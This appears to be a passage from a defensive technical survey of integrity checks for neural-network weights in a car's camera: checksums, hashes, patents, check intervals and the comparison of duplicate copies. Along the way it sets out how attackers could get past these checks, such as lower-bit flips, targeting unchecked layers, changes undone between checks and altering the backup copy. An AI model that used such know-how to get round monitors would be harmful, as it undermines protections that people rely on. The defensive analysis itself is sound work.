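| Second weight negated, first two weights flipped | −123 − 125 + 12 + 7 = −229 | 1, 0 | Detected |

The mask helped here because it gave the two weights opposite signs. A random mask gives them the same sign half the time, and then the flips still cancel. Interleaving reduces this risk, because an attacker who doesn't know the order can't easily place two flips in one group.

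RADAR's key has only 65,536 possible values, so an attacker who knew the weights, the grouping and a layer's signatures could try every key in moments. RADAR therefore depends on keeping both the key and the signatures in memory that the attacker can't reach.

Li and colleagues measured how much accuracy the networks regained after ten flips, with interleaving switched on. They estimated the running time with gem5, a program that simulates computer hardware.

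| | ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | CIFAR-10, ten classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
| Weights per group | 8 | 512 |
| Accuracy before the attack | 90.15% | 69.79% |
| Accuracy after ten flips | 18.01% | 0.18% |
| Accuracy after zeroing the bad groups | 81.07% | 60.69% |
| Memory for signatures | 8.2 KB | 5.6 KB |
| Extra running time | 5.27% | 1.83% |

The RADAR abstract gives an overhead of less than 1 per cent, but that figure is for ResNet-18 without interleaving. Using a 13-bit CRC for each group of ResNet-18 weights would have added about five times as much running time as RADAR and taken 36.4 KB of storage.

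RADAR detected about 96% of the bit flips in ResNet-18. An alarm needs only one detected flip, so this figure understates how often RADAR would catch an attack. In a simulation of a million attacks, each making ten random top-bit flips in a layer of 512 weights, about one attack in 100,000 went undetected when RADAR checked the weights in groups of 32.

An attacker who knows about RADAR could avoid the top bit. Flipping the second-highest bit changes M by 64, and the signature changes only if M crosses a multiple of 128, which happens about half the time. Flipping the lowest bit changes the signature about once in 128 times. To do similar damage to ResNet-20 with second-highest bits, the attacker needed about 30 flips instead of ten. Li and colleagues recommend a third signature bit for this case, which helps find and zero all the bad groups. Two bits would still be enough to raise an alarm,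 because 30 flips in separate groups, each with an even chance of detection, would all escape only about once in a billion attacks.

A single flip in a lower bit is harder to detect. *SBFA* (2025) shows that one flip can make a language model's answers near-random while the altered weight stays within the normal range for its layer. If an attacker finds a harmful flip below the top bit, RADAR may have no better than an even chance of detecting it, and if the first check misses the flip, every later check will too. A SHA-256 digest would detect it on the first check.

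Zeroing the corrupted groups of weights left ResNet-18 about nine percentage points less accurate than the undamaged model. In the camera, the security processor should raise the alarm before it zeroes anything. The zeroed weights also won't match the signed digests, so the model needs a proper repair even if it seems to work again.

### HASHTAG

RADAR checks every layer with a weak checksum. *HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) uses a somewhat stronger one, but only on the layers an attacker is most likely to target.

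To find those layers, they estimate how much the network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, would change if a weight changed sign. They chose a sign change because the usual attack nearly always causes one. For a weight p, the sensitivity is

S(p) = (L(p) − L(−p))² ≈ (2p × ∂L/∂p)²

where L is the loss and ∂L/∂p is the rate at which it changes with the weight. Computing the exact difference would require a separate run of the network for every weight. The approximation needs only the rates, which a single backward calculation of the kind used in training gives for all the weights at once. A weight of 0.5 with a rate of 0.2 scores higher than a weight of 0.05 with a rate of 1, so a steep rate alone doesn't make a weight a target.

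A layer's score is the average sensitivity of its five most sensitive weights, because on average the attack hit no layer more than about five times. The calculation used 20 images from each class.

HASHTAG then computes an 8-bit Pearson hash of each chosen layer. This hash uses a table T that lists the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order. It takes the weights one byte at a time, in a secret order:

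hᵢ = T(hᵢ₋₁ ⊕ xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the next weight, hᵢ₋₁ is the hash so far, and ⊕ is XOR. As a toy example, suppose the weights and hashes are numbers from 0 to 3, T turns 0 into 2, 1 into 0, 2 into 3 and 3 into 1, and the hash starts at 0. The weights 1, 3, 2 give the hashes 0, 1, 1. If the first weight changes to 2, the hashes become 3, 2, 2. The final hash is now 2 instead of 1, so the check detects the change.

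Changing a single weight always changes the final hash. Each number appears in T only once, so if the remaining weights are unchanged, two different values can never become the same at a later step. If two weights change, the second change can undo the effect of the first. In the toy example, also changing the last weight from 2 to 1 brings the final hash back to 1. Only one value of the last weight does this, so in the full version an attacker who doesn't know the order has a 1 in 256 chance of choosing it.

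If an attacker changes more than one weight in each of l checked layers, the chance that every hash still matches is (1/256)ˡ, or 1 in 65,536 for two layers. The paper calls this expression a lower bound on detection, but it is the chance that the changes go undetected.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar attacked each of six 8-bit networks 50 times and timed the check on a Jetson TX2, an embedded board. The table shows the smallest number of layers they had to check to detect every attack.

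| Network | Layers in total | Layers checked | Time to check | Time to run the network on the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 11 | 1 | 0.1 ms | 110.7 ms |
| ResNet20 | 20 | 2 | 0.1 ms | 59.4 ms |
| AlexNet | 8 | 1 | 1.3 ms | 240.7 ms |
| ResNet18 | 21 | 2 | 0.7 ms | 198.5 ms |
| ResNet34 | 37 | 3 | 1.8 ms | 229.7 ms |
| MobileNetV2 | 53 | 5 | 0.1 ms | 182.2 ms |

The check raised no false alarms, because unchanged weights always give the same hash. Each checked layer needed 257 bytes of storage, one for the hash and 256 for the table.

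The paper also reports that HASHTAG is 175 to 183 times faster than RADAR when each check's time is divided by the time its network takes to run. This measure favours HASHTAG because a slower network makes the check's relative time smaller, and ResNet18 took 20.9 seconds to run in HASHTAG's test program on the board's processor, compared with 3.3 seconds on RADAR's simulated processor.

Leaving layers unchecked can let attacks go undetected. HASHTAG detected 96.2 per cent of attacks on MobileNetV2 when it checked three layers instead of five. Finding every altered weight is harder than detecting an attack, and HASHTAG had to check seven layers of ResNet18 and eight of ResNet20 to do it.

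An attacker who knows which layers are checked is a larger problem. The paper's threat model includes such an attacker, but its experiments used the standard attack, which does not try to avoid those layers. In MobileNetV2, an attacker could alter 48 of the 53 layers without risk of detection. Attacking only those layers might take more bit flips, but no measurement shows how many.

HASHTAG's ranking is still useful for deciding what to check first. The camera could hash its most sensitive layers on every frame and work through the rest more slowly, so that no layer goes unchecked.

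### One partition at a time

A large network doesn't always use all its weights for every input, and a device may run several networks for different tasks. Micron's *Artificial neural network integrity verification*, a patent granted in 2022, describes a design that checks the part about to be used. It divides the network into partitions, each with its own weights and biases, and keeps a table of their digests:

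DIGESTₙ = HASH(S ‖ B)

S stands for all the weights in partition n and B for all its biases, always in the same order. The patent also allows a keyed version, HMAC, which is a common message authentication code.

The example is a car's control unit with three controllers. The main controller collects sensor data and operates the brakes and steering. An AI controller runs the network, and a safety controller does the checking:

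1. The main controller passes on sensor data, and the unit works out which partition it needs.
2. The AI controller reads that partition's weights and biases from memory and starts the calculation.
3. Meanwhile, the safety controller receives the same weights and the stored digest, and computes a new digest.
4. If the digests differ, the safety controller sends a warning to the main controller, which decides what to do.

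Running the check and the calculation at the same time saves time, but the result can be ready before the check has finished. The main controller then has to hold the result or risk braking based on altered weights. One of the patent's claims avoids this by requiring the digests to match before an output is produced.

For an authorised update, the unit authenticates the new weights, replaces the old ones and computes new digests for the partitions that changed. A device using this design has to switch the weights and digests together to avoid a false alarm.

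Some weaknesses of the patented design depend on how a manufacturer builds it. The digest table sits in the same storage as the weights, so an attacker who can write there could replace both unless the table uses HMAC or has a signature. In one version, the AI controller passes the weights to the safety controller, so malware on the AI controller could pass along a clean copy. The patent lists MD5 and SHA-1 among the possible hash functions, but researchers can make different files with the same digest under either, so a new device should use SHA-256. Micron gives no measurements of speed or detection.

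A related patent application, *Determining Validity Of Data Read From Memory By A Controller*, applies the same idea while a device is loading its model. The device copies a network's matrices into working memory row by row and checks the digest of each row before copying the next. This finds a bad row early but can't detect changes after loading.

*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a small research car, the QCar, whose control unit regularly computes a SHA-256 digest of the weights of the YOLOv8 object detector. The digest also covers the detection thresholds and the file that links class numbers to labels. The car switches to a backup if the digest does not match the expected value.

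The list should also include the computational graph, the part of a model file that sets out which operations the network performs and in what order. *ShadowLogic* (2025) describes backdoors that alter only this graph, so every digest of the weights still matches. The paper recommends hashing or signing the full graph definition.

### Newer schemes that check the calculation

Several schemes from 2025 and 2026 run the check as part of the model's calculation or alongside it. They can detect some faults that a digest of the stored weights would miss, though each has its own gaps.

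BitShield, the defence for models compiled into stand-alone programs, never compares the weights with a record. After each prediction, it calculates how strongly the last layer would have to change to turn the answer into a random guess. For an undamaged model, the size of this change stays within a typical range. The designers measure its minimum, average and maximum on the training data, then widen the range a little:

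lowest accepted = minimum − e × (average − minimum)

highest accepted = maximum + e × (maximum − average)

BitShield sets e to 0.3. If the training values ran from 2 to 12 with an average of 5, it would accept anything from 1.1 to 14.1.

The program also scrambles some of the numbers in this calculation, using the correct checksum of its own code. While it runs, it recomputes the checksum and uses it to unscramble them. If an attacker has flipped a bit in the code, the unscrambled numbers are wrong and the calculation's result usually falls outside the accepted range.

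Yanzuo Chen and colleagues tested BitShield with simulated bit flips based on a survey of 40 memory modules. The attacker in these tests knew how BitShield worked and avoided the bits most likely to set it off. On average, 7.5 per cent of attacks on the weights still succeeded, and this rose to 15.3 per cent when the attacker could avoid up to 90 per cent of the bits that affected the check.

Because BitShield monitors the model's behaviour, an unusual image can trigger a false alarm. It raised none on ordinary test images, but it flagged 1.32 per cent of images from unrelated collections when protecting ResNet50. If unfamiliar scenes triggered it at the same rate, the camera, at 30 frames a second, would raise a false alarm about every two and a half seconds. A digest avoids this problem because it depends on the weights and not on the image. BitShield would therefore work better as an extra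 check on the program's code than as the camera's main weight alarm.

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) tests a language model by running it on a fixed piece of text. It takes the array of numbers the model produces just before choosing the next word and compares it with a stored copy. A changed weight usually alters at least one of those numbers, but faults in a cache or in the arithmetic can also alter them when every stored weight is correct.

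The researchers flipped one random bit at a time, half a million times in each of ten models. The length of the test text, measured in tokens (words or parts of words), greatly affected the results.

| Length of the test text | Single flips detected | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8.1 to 47.6% | 0.3 to 0.7% |
| 200 tokens | 91.1 to 99.8% | 1.0 to 7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 96.8 to 99.9% | 3.5 to 28.9% |

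These overheads are for one check after every answer of up to 200 tokens, on a data-centre GPU. In a separate test on one Llama model, LM-Fix detected all the PrisonBreak attacks, which used 5 to 25 bit flips.

The missed flips were mostly in the lowest bits, and the researchers found that they had no meaningful effect on how well the models predicted text. This is reassuring about accidental changes but less so about deliberate ones, because average performance on ordinary text wouldn't reveal a backdoor.

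A test input also can't reveal a change in weights that the model doesn't use to process it. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router may never send the test text to the altered sub-network. In an image network, if a unit outputs zero for the test image, changing the weights that multiply that output has no effect on the result. The camera could run a test image once a second using about 3 per cent of its computing time, but it would still need digests.

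The stored answer has to come from the same kind of system, because small rounding differences can change the numbers. *Exact Embedding Verification on an Edge NPU* (2026) warns that an exact comparison is meaningful only if the same computation produced the reference. It recommends recording the accelerator model, the compiled graph, and the runtime and firmware versions with the reference. A camera maker would have to record the test answers again after every software update that affected the arithmetic.

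The fastest checks use dedicated circuits. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) describes one that checks weights in blocks of 16 as they move from memory to the accelerator's arithmetic units. An error-correcting code computes 14 check bits from the top seven bits of every weight in a block. A secret stream of bits scrambles the check bits, which replace the lowest bit of 14 of the weights. As each block passes, the circuit unscrambles the check bits and tests whether they still match the rest of the block.

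SANAI's error check needs no extra memory because the check bits are stored inside the weights. It covers 126 of the 128 bits in a block and can detect any combination of up to four flips in them. In a design for an accelerator with 64 arithmetic units, the checking circuit added 0.41 per cent to the area and caused no delay. These figures come from chip-design software, not a manufactured chip. The check only flags errors, but a separate part of SANAI can repair damaged weights.

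SANAI's circuit is strong against Rowhammer and radiation, but it isn't a message authentication code. Certain patterns of five or more flips turn one valid block into another, and the secret stream doesn't prevent this because it cancels out when the circuit unscrambles the bits. An attacker using Rowhammer could rarely produce such a pattern within 16 weights, but malware that can write to the weights could do it easily, so the camera would still need a slower SHA-256 check as well. The manufacturer would have to compute the signed digests after adding the check bits, since adding them changes the weights.

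### Setting the check interval

Suppose the camera's security processor divides a model into 1,024 blocks of 4,096 bytes and checks 32 of them each time the model processes a frame. At 30 frames a second, the processor has to hash just under 4 MB a second.

If it goes through the blocks in a fixed rotation, it reads every block once in 1,024 ÷ 32 = 32 inferences. It will therefore find a lasting change within about 1.1 seconds. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 30 metres in that time.

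The drawback of a fixed rotation is that an attacker can learn it. The checker could instead pick 32 blocks at random for each inference, independently of its earlier choices. The altered block then has a 1 in 32 chance of being among them each time, so finding it takes 32 inferences on average. But bad luck can make the wait much longer. The chance of having found the change after n inferences is

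1 − (31/32)ⁿ

This passes 95 per cent at n = 95, after about 3.2 seconds and 88 metres. For 99 per cent, n is 146.

A compromise is to shuffle the blocks into a new secret order for each round of 32 inferences. The checker still reads every block once per round, but nobody can predict when. Detection takes longest when a block is changed just after being read first in one round and then comes last in the next.

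| Order of checking | Average wait | Longest wait | Can an attacker predict the next reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rotation | 16.5 inferences | 32 inferences | Yes |
| New shuffle each round | About 19 inferences | 63 inferences | Rarely, near the end of a round |
| Independent random choice | 32 inferences | No limit | No |

The shuffle is probably the best choice for the camera. It increases the average wait only slightly and keeps a firm limit on the longest wait, which a safety engineer needs.

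The checker can read some blocks more often than others. If the biases and scales take up 0.2 per cent of the model, as in some of the networks described earlier, they fill about two blocks. The checker can read those two on every inference and use its other 30 readings for the remaining 1,022 blocks. A full rotation then takes 35 inferences instead of 32, but the checker detects any lasting change to the biases and scales, where changes do the most damage, within one frame.

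The checking rate should depend on how long the device can use bad weights before the harm is unacceptable. Suppose the engineers set that limit for the camera at half a second, or 15 frames. With a fixed rotation, the checker has to read at least 1,024 ÷ 15, or 69 blocks per inference. This is about 8.5 MB a second, less than a tenth of the capacity of a processor that hashes 100 MB a second. With a new shuffle each round, the longest wait is nearly two rounds, so the checker would need to read about twice as many blocks per inference. The half second also has to include the time to compute the digest and deliver the alarm, so the required rate is somewhat higher in both cases.

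The time needed to prepare a Rowhammer attack is a poor guide to how long the camera can safely run on altered weights. Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that longer intervals between checks are also safe because Rowhammer is slow, citing GPUHammer, which took about 30 hours per memory bank to produce a useful flip. But much of an attacker's time goes into searching for weak cells, which Chen and colleagues estimate takes about 17.5 hours for 256 MB of ordinary memory. An attacker can finish that search before touching the model, and the later flip can be quick.

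Some systems have a natural point for a check. LM-Fix holds back a language model's answer until the check has passed. Yamamoto and Matsuura check shared cache data before each batch of requests, so a corrupted block can affect at most one batch, however long it stays in memory. A camera that helps with braking can't wait as long, so it must either process a few frames with possibly corrupted weights or use a circuit fast enough to check every weight as it loads.

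### Changes that an attacker undoes between checks

All these waiting times assume that the change lasts until the checker next reads the block. Suppose the checker reads a block at frame 1 and again at frame 33. Malware alters a weight in the block after frame 5 and restores it after frame 30. The camera has used the wrong weight for 25 frames, but both digests match. A longer digest or a stronger key would not reveal the change, because a digest depends only on what the memory holds when the checker reads it.

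If the checker picks 32 of the 1,024 blocks at random, independently for each inference, it has about a 55 per cent chance of catching a change to one block that lasts 25 frames. For a change that lasts only three frames, the chance is about 9 per cent. An attacker who repeats the three-frame change 20 times has about an 85 per cent chance of being detected at least once, but one well-timed attempt might be enough to make a car miss a pedestrian.

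Even this works only if malware can't tell when a check is about to begin.

Temporary changes are mainly a problem with malware that has permission to write to the weights, because an induced bit flip usually lasts until the rotation reaches it. Making the weights read-only after loading and recording writes with a circuit like the one in RATA, both described earlier, help here.

The other approach is to check the weights each time they are used, as RADAR and SANAI do. Li and colleagues chose it because attacks during operation can evade periodic checks. But both schemes are fast because they use short checksums, which malware with full write access is more likely to pass. Unless the camera has a circuit that can compute a full message authentication code as fast as the accelerator runs, it needs a fast check on every use and a slower digest that covers the weights in rotation.

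## Comparing duplicate copies in separate virtual machines

If malware alters a weight and restores it before the next reading, every digest still matches. But while the weight is altered, the camera may give wrong answers, and an intact second copy processing the same images would give different ones. Comparing the two copies' outputs can therefore reveal some changes that checking the stored bits misses. It can also reveal faults in the arithmetic or in one copy's code, which leave the weights unchanged.

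The drawback is that the result depends on which images the camera captures. Changing a weight always changes its digest, but it may change the network's answer for only a few images.

### The Apex patents

The patents from Apex Artificial Intelligence Industries describe this method in some detail. Patent Leaderboard's *Kenneth A. Abeloe* lists 18 patents by their inventor on controlling neural networks, granted between March 2019 and December 2024. Many repeat the same designs with different claims, the numbered statements that define what a patent protects.

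Abeloe (2019), in *Self-correcting controller systems and methods of limiting the operation of neural networks*, sets out the basic arrangement:

1. The manufacturer trains a network and copies its structure and weights into a second one.
2. The machine runs the two networks at the same time on the same input, each in its own virtual machine. Only the main network's output controls the machine.
3. A separate controller watches the output for what the patent calls triggering events.
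4. If one occurs, the controller shuts down the main network and uses the backup's output instead.

Because the backup is already running, it can take over without first loading its weights.

The controller can be firmware, which *Apparatus and method for monitoring and controlling of a neural network* (2023) describes as software permanently programmed into read-only memory. In this version, nothing on the machine can modify the controller, and only the original manufacturer's authorised system can replace it. The patents also allow the controller to run as ordinary software in its own virtual machine, but then malware that takes over the hypervisor could stop it from raising an alarm.

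The controller can detect some triggering events with only one copy of the network, by checking whether an output lies within a permitted range. It discards an out-of-range output that is harmless. If the output could cause injury or damage, the controller can shut the machine down or tell the user to take over. This check would catch a command to steer further than the wheels can turn, but not a missed pedestrian, because "no pedestrian" is within the permitted range.

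Apex Artificial Intelligence Industries also lists events that suggest a security breach. They include an attempt to modify the controller, an attack on a remote device, and a case in which nearly identical networks on two virtual machines start to give different outputs. After any triggering event, the controller can take one or more of these actions:

- hand control to a person
- switch to the backup networks
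- switch to the backup networks and then hand control to a person
- start emergency procedures and tell a person to take over
- stop the machine's operation
- begin a self-shutdown
- retrain the networks

Retraining is a poor response to altered weights. If it starts from the altered values, it may leave a backdoor in place, and it overwrites the evidence of what the attacker changed.

### The security processor in the patents

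The same 2019 patent describes something closer to a complete weight alarm. Its example is a self-driving vehicle with three cameras and two networks. One network aligns the camera images, and the other finds nearby vehicles and gives a confidence level for each. An exception generator raises a signal if a confidence level is too low or if too many vehicles of a certain class are nearby.

Both networks run in one virtual machine, and duplicates of both run in another. A security processor is connected to the original pair. If it detects an unauthorised source trying to alter them, it raises an alarm, and the exception generator starts taking its information from the duplicates.

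*Apparatus and method for monitoring and controlling of a neural network* repeats this passage almost word for word. In both patents, the passage appears in the general description and not in the claims. Five more patents, granted between October 2020 and December 2024, have the same title as the 2023 patent, and patents in a series like this usually share most of their description.

The passage doesn't explain how the processor recognises an unauthorised source, what it compares the weights with or how often it checks them. Its reference to an attempt to alter the networks would fit malware trying to write to protected memory. A Rowhammer flip involves no such write, so a processor that checked only for forbidden writes would miss it.

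The processor also monitors only the original networks. An attacker could alter the duplicates first and then make an obvious attempt to alter the originals, so that the alarm switches the vehicle to the altered duplicates. The camera's security processor should therefore check both copies continuously.

### Counting disagreements

*Group of neural networks ensuring integrity* (Abeloe, 2022) gives the most specific rules for comparing outputs. A comparator measures the difference between the main and backup networks' outputs, and a counter records how often the difference exceeds a limit. If this happens more than a set number of times within a set period, the controller stops using the main network's output and can switch to the backup's.

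The limit on the difference between the two outputs is a percentage of their average. Suppose the main model gives a pedestrian score of 0.90 and the backup gives 0.80. The average is 0.85 and the difference is 0.10, or 11.8 per cent of the average. The patent gives two example settings, one for noisy input and one for machines that need precision.

| | Noisy input | High precision |
|---|---|---|
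| Difference that counts | Over 10% of the average | Over 0.1% of the average |
| Number of differences that trips the counter | 11 | 2 |
| Period | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond, or up to a second or longer |

The one-millisecond period is too short for a camera. At 30 frames a second, the frames are about 33 milliseconds apart, so the period contains at most one comparison. The counter needs 2 mismatches to trip on the strict setting and 11 on the loose one, so it couldn't trip on either, even if the two copies disagreed on every frame. The period would suit a controller that produces at least 1,000 outputs a second with the strict setting, or 10,000 with the loose one. It could also work for a camera if the comparator counted every number in a frame's output separately, but the patent doesn't describe this.

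A later patent with the same title, *Group of neural networks ensuring integrity* (2024), includes the one-millisecond period in its claims. Its main claim covers the comparator but does not specify a period, so a manufacturer could choose a longer one.

With a one-second period, both settings work. The strict counter can trip one frame after the first disagreement, when a car at 100 km/h has travelled just under a metre. The loose counter trips at least ten frames after the first disagreement, or about 9 metres. It also does not trip on any fault that affects fewer than 11 of the 30 frames in a second.

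Percentage differences can also be misleading. If one copy gives a score of 0.001 and the other 0.002, the difference is 67 per cent of the average, although both scores mean that almost certainly nobody is there. Scores of 0.51 and 0.49 differ by only 4 per cent, but if the camera warns the driver at 0.50, only one copy would give a warning. The comparator should therefore also check whether the two outputs would lead to the same action.

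If a network has 8-bit output scores from 0 to 255, the strict limit of 0.1 per cent requires the two scores to be identical. The smallest nonzero difference between them is one step, which is at least 0.39 per cent of their average.

An object detector's output is harder to compare because it is a list of boxes drawn around objects, and the comparator first has to match the boxes from one copy with those from the other. A common measure divides the area where two boxes overlap by the total area they cover. If both copies draw a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high around the same pedestrian, but one box is 4 pixels further to the right, the overlap is 3,600 square pixels and the total is 4,400. The result is 0.82, which is high enough that most designers would treat the boxes as marking the same object. A box with no match in the other copy's output is a more serious disagreement, since one copy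 may have missed a pedestrian.

The comparator also has to compare outputs for the same image. At 100 km/h, a car moves almost a metre between frames, so comparing the main model's output for frame 500 with the backup's for frame 501 would show differences even if both copies were intact. Each image needs a number that stays with its output, and an output that doesn't arrive in time should count as a disagreement.

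### Confidence and consistency

*Group of neural networks ensuring integrity* also describes two running measures of how well the networks agree. They compare the confidence of the network in use, Cᵢ, with that of a control network, C꜀, over N comparisons:

confidence measure = Σ(Cᵢ − C꜀) / N

consistency measure = Nₚ / N

Nₚ is the number of comparisons in which the two confidences differ by less than a chosen threshold. In the camera, the backup could serve as the control network. The table shows four frames with a threshold of 0.05.

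| Frame | Main model | Backup | Difference in confidence | Within 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pedestrian, 0.92 | Pedestrian, 0.90 | +0.02 | Yes |
| 2 | Pedestrian, 0.70 | Pedestrian, 0.90 | −0.20 | No |
| 3 | Empty road, 0.94 | Pedestrian, 0.93 | +0.01 | Yes |
| 4 | Pedestrian, 0.97 | Pedestrian, 0.80 | +0.17 | No |

The positive and negative differences cancel out to zero, so the copies appear to agree perfectly on the confidence measure. The average absolute difference, 0.10, is more informative. The consistency measure is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5.

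In frame 3, one copy classifies the road as empty and the other detects a pedestrian. Both measures miss this dangerous disagreement and count the frame as consistent, because the two copies have about the same confidence in their opposite answers.

Another version in the same patent does compare the answers themselves. It divides the number of agreements by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.75 here, and takes a weighted average of this rate and a measure based on the differences in confidence. A builder would have to adjust one of the two before averaging them, because the agreement rate rises as the copies match more closely, while the differences shrink. For an alarm, it is probably better to keep them separate, because an average could hide a serious disagreement.

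These measures are more useful for spotting slow trends. If the average difference rises from 0.01 to 0.04 over a week without an authorised update, something may be wrong even if the answers still agree.

The patent also describes running the second network on only a sample of the video frames. Running it on every tenth frame would cut its computation by about 90 per cent, but the comparator would then miss nine out of ten isolated wrong answers.

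### Waiting for a backdoor to show

Suppose an attacker has altered the main model so that it gives a wrong answer for one image in 100,000. The backup is intact, and the comparator checks only the two models' final answers. If the wrong answers come at random, the first disagreement appears after 100,000 frames on average. At 30 frames a second, this takes about 56 minutes, with a 5 per cent chance of taking more than 2 hours and 46 minutes. A digest scan that covers all the weights every 32 frames would find the same change within about 1.1 seconds.

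| Method | Average time until detection |
|---|---|
| Digest scan in a fixed rotation | About half a second |
| Comparing every frame, alarm at the first disagreement | 56 minutes |
| Comparing every tenth frame, alarm at the first disagreement | 9.3 hours |
| Comparing every frame, alarm at two disagreements within a second | More than four months of continuous driving |

The last row shows how much a counter can weaken the comparison. Two independent events that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance per frame will very rarely happen within the same second. Real triggers are likely to last longer. For example, a sticker that an attacker uses as a trigger on a road sign may stay in view for two seconds and affect up to 60 frames in a row, so the strict counter would trip almost at once.

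The average time also matters less when the attacker decides where the trigger appears. The copies may agree for months and first disagree during the attack, when the car reaches the altered sign. The comparator can still prevent harm if it blocks the wrong answer before the car acts on it, but it gives no earlier warning.

Comparing the networks' raw scores instead of their final answers should detect alterations sooner, because an altered weight often changes a score slightly even when the answer stays the same. For example, the main model might give "pedestrian" a score of 201 while the backup gives it 203. If intact copies always produce identical scores, even this small difference is enough to reveal the change. Some alterations will still be missed, because rounding can hide a small difference and a changed weight has no effect on images where its input is zero.

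Comparing the copies' outputs is still better than checking digests at catching brief changes that malware undoes between two readings, because an attacker must change the output to affect the car's behaviour.

### Choosing revealing test images

The camera can also run stored test images, without waiting for a revealing image to appear on the road. The choice of image matters because most images are so easy to classify that a small change in the weights won't alter the answer.

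A very simple classifier might multiply its input x by a weight of 5 and report a pedestrian if the result is above 10. The boundary between the two answers is then at x = 2. If an attacker lowers the weight to 4.9, the boundary moves to about 2.04.

| Test input | Result with weight 5 | Result with weight 4.9 | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 14.7 | No |
| 2.01 | 10.05 | 9.849 | Yes |

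An input close to a model's decision boundary can reveal a change that an ordinary input would miss. TamperNN (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) uses this idea to find inputs, called markers, whose classification is likely to change if someone tampers with the model. The user records the correct classifications and later runs the markers through the deployed model to check whether it still produces them.

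Le Merrer and Trédan first tested the method on three types of network that recognise handwritten digits. They altered these networks with backdoors, further training, compression, quantisation and watermarking, which embeds a hidden mark of ownership in a model. They then tested the method on five large face-recognition networks, including VGG16 and MobileNet, and concluded that a user could detect tampering efficiently from the model's answers alone.

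No single marker has to be reliable. If a particular alteration has a 10 per cent chance of changing the answer to each marker, independently of the others, 50 markers will reveal it with a probability of

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 99.5 per cent

Checking all 50 markers at one per second takes 50 seconds, which is much slower than a digest scan. But this test doesn't need access to the weights, so it can check a copy in accelerator memory that the security processor can't read.

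The markers have to stay secret, because an attacker who has them could keep adjusting the altered weights until the model gave the right answer for every marker again. The manufacturer should also choose the markers using the final 8-bit model on the camera's own type of accelerator. A marker close enough to the decision boundary to reveal a small attack may also be classified differently after an authorised conversion or a change in rounding.

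### Two copies and three

When two copies disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Some designs from Apex Artificial Intelligence Industries assume that the main copy is wrong. In one version, if the two outputs differ, the controller takes the first network offline and runs only the second.

An attacker could exploit that rule by altering the backup. The two outputs would then differ, so the controller would shut down the intact main model and switch control to the altered backup. The comparison would have made the attack worse, because the backup's output had no effect on the machine before the switch.

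Digests can often settle the question. After a disagreement, the security processor can check all the weights of both copies:

- If only one copy fails, the camera can use the other.
- If both fail, it can't rely on either.
- If both pass, the fault may lie in the code or the arithmetic, or malware may already have restored the weights. The camera shouldn't rely on either copy until it finds the cause.

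At 100 MB a second, hashing two 3.4 MB models takes about 68 milliseconds, or roughly two frames. During that time the camera could act on the more cautious output, for example by warning the driver if either copy detects a pedestrian. This rule suits warnings better than braking, because braking hard for a pedestrian who isn't there can also cause a crash.

A third copy makes a vote possible. If one copy reports an empty road and the other two report a pedestrian, the camera accepts the majority result and marks the disagreeing copy for checking. For numbers, it can take the middle value, which one faulty copy distorts less than the average. If the copies estimate the distance to a pedestrian as 20, 20.1 and 35 metres, the middle value is 20.1 metres and the average is about 25.

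If each copy gives a wrong answer with probability p, and the errors are independent, the probability that at least two of the three are wrong on the same frame is

3p² − 2p³

For p = 1 in 100,000, this is about 3 in 10 billion, or once in three and a half years of continuous driving at 30 frames a second. A single copy gives a wrong answer every 56 minutes on average.

But the calculation holds only if the errors are independent. If even 1 per cent of each copy's errors also occur in the other two, all three will be wrong together about once in 10 million frames, or once every four days. Adding a fourth or fifth identical copy wouldn't help with those shared errors.

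Three copies also need about three times the computing power, and a 3.4 MB model takes up 10.2 MB of memory. Keeping the third copy idle and running it only when the other two disagree reduces the computing power needed, but each disagreement then takes one inference longer to resolve. The idle copy needs the same digest checks as the others.

The component that compares the copies' outputs or counts their votes also needs protection. In some of the Apex claims, this component is a neural network, so an attacker could alter its weights. *Apparatus and method for monitoring and controlling of a neural network*, for instance, claims a third network that compares the outputs of two others and can stop the first if confidence falls below 60 per cent. A short program that subtracts two numbers is much easier to verify and would usually be a better choice.

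### When all the copies are wrong together

Comparing two copies cannot reveal tampering if both were loaded from the same altered file. If a thief replaces the camera's only weight file, or the manufacturer signs a bad one, both virtual machines load the same backdoor. They then give the same wrong answer to every image containing the trigger, so the comparator detects no difference. Giving each virtual machine its own file protects against a thief who replaces only one, but not against a bad update that both accept.

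Virtual machines that load the weights from separate files may still share one copy in memory. Some hypervisors save space by finding identical blocks of memory in different virtual machines, such as two copies of the same weights, and keeping a single physical copy. If software in one machine writes to a shared block, the hypervisor first makes a private copy, so the other machine is unaffected. But a bit flip caused by Rowhammer or radiation doesn't trigger this copying, so it changes the weights for both machines at once. The camera maker should turn off memory sharing for the memory that holds the weights.

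The copies may also share an accelerator. If both virtual machines use the same multiply-and-add circuits, a permanent fault there could produce the same error in both. If the accelerator's driver detects that the models are identical and loads only one set of weights, there are no longer two separate copies to compare.

The patent application *Autonomous Driving Controller Encrypted Communications* (2019) describes a more strongly separated arrangement, in which several processors work in parallel on the same sensor data, each with its own security processor and safety subsystem. If each processor also has its own memory, a bit flip in one memory chip can't affect the others. Because the processors share sensor data, a dirty lens or a misleading road sign could still cause errors in all of them.

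Training on the device can introduce another shared fault. Abeloe's 2019 design trains the backup whenever it trains the main network, to keep the two nearly identical. If an attacker supplies bad training data, both copies learn from it. Keeping the factory weights in the backup prevents this, but the two will disagree more often for legitimate reasons as the main network learns.

### Making the copies differ

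A backup that differs from the main model is less likely to share its faults. The Apex patents allow such differences. In *Group of neural networks ensuring integrity*, the networks can have different weights, structures and training data.

The manufacturer can choose how much protection to add. Each row in the table adds some, but usually also makes intact copies disagree more.

| How the backup differs | What it helps to detect | Disagreement between intact copies |
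|---|---|---|
| Same weights in separate memory | Changes to one copy | None, if the arithmetic is identical |
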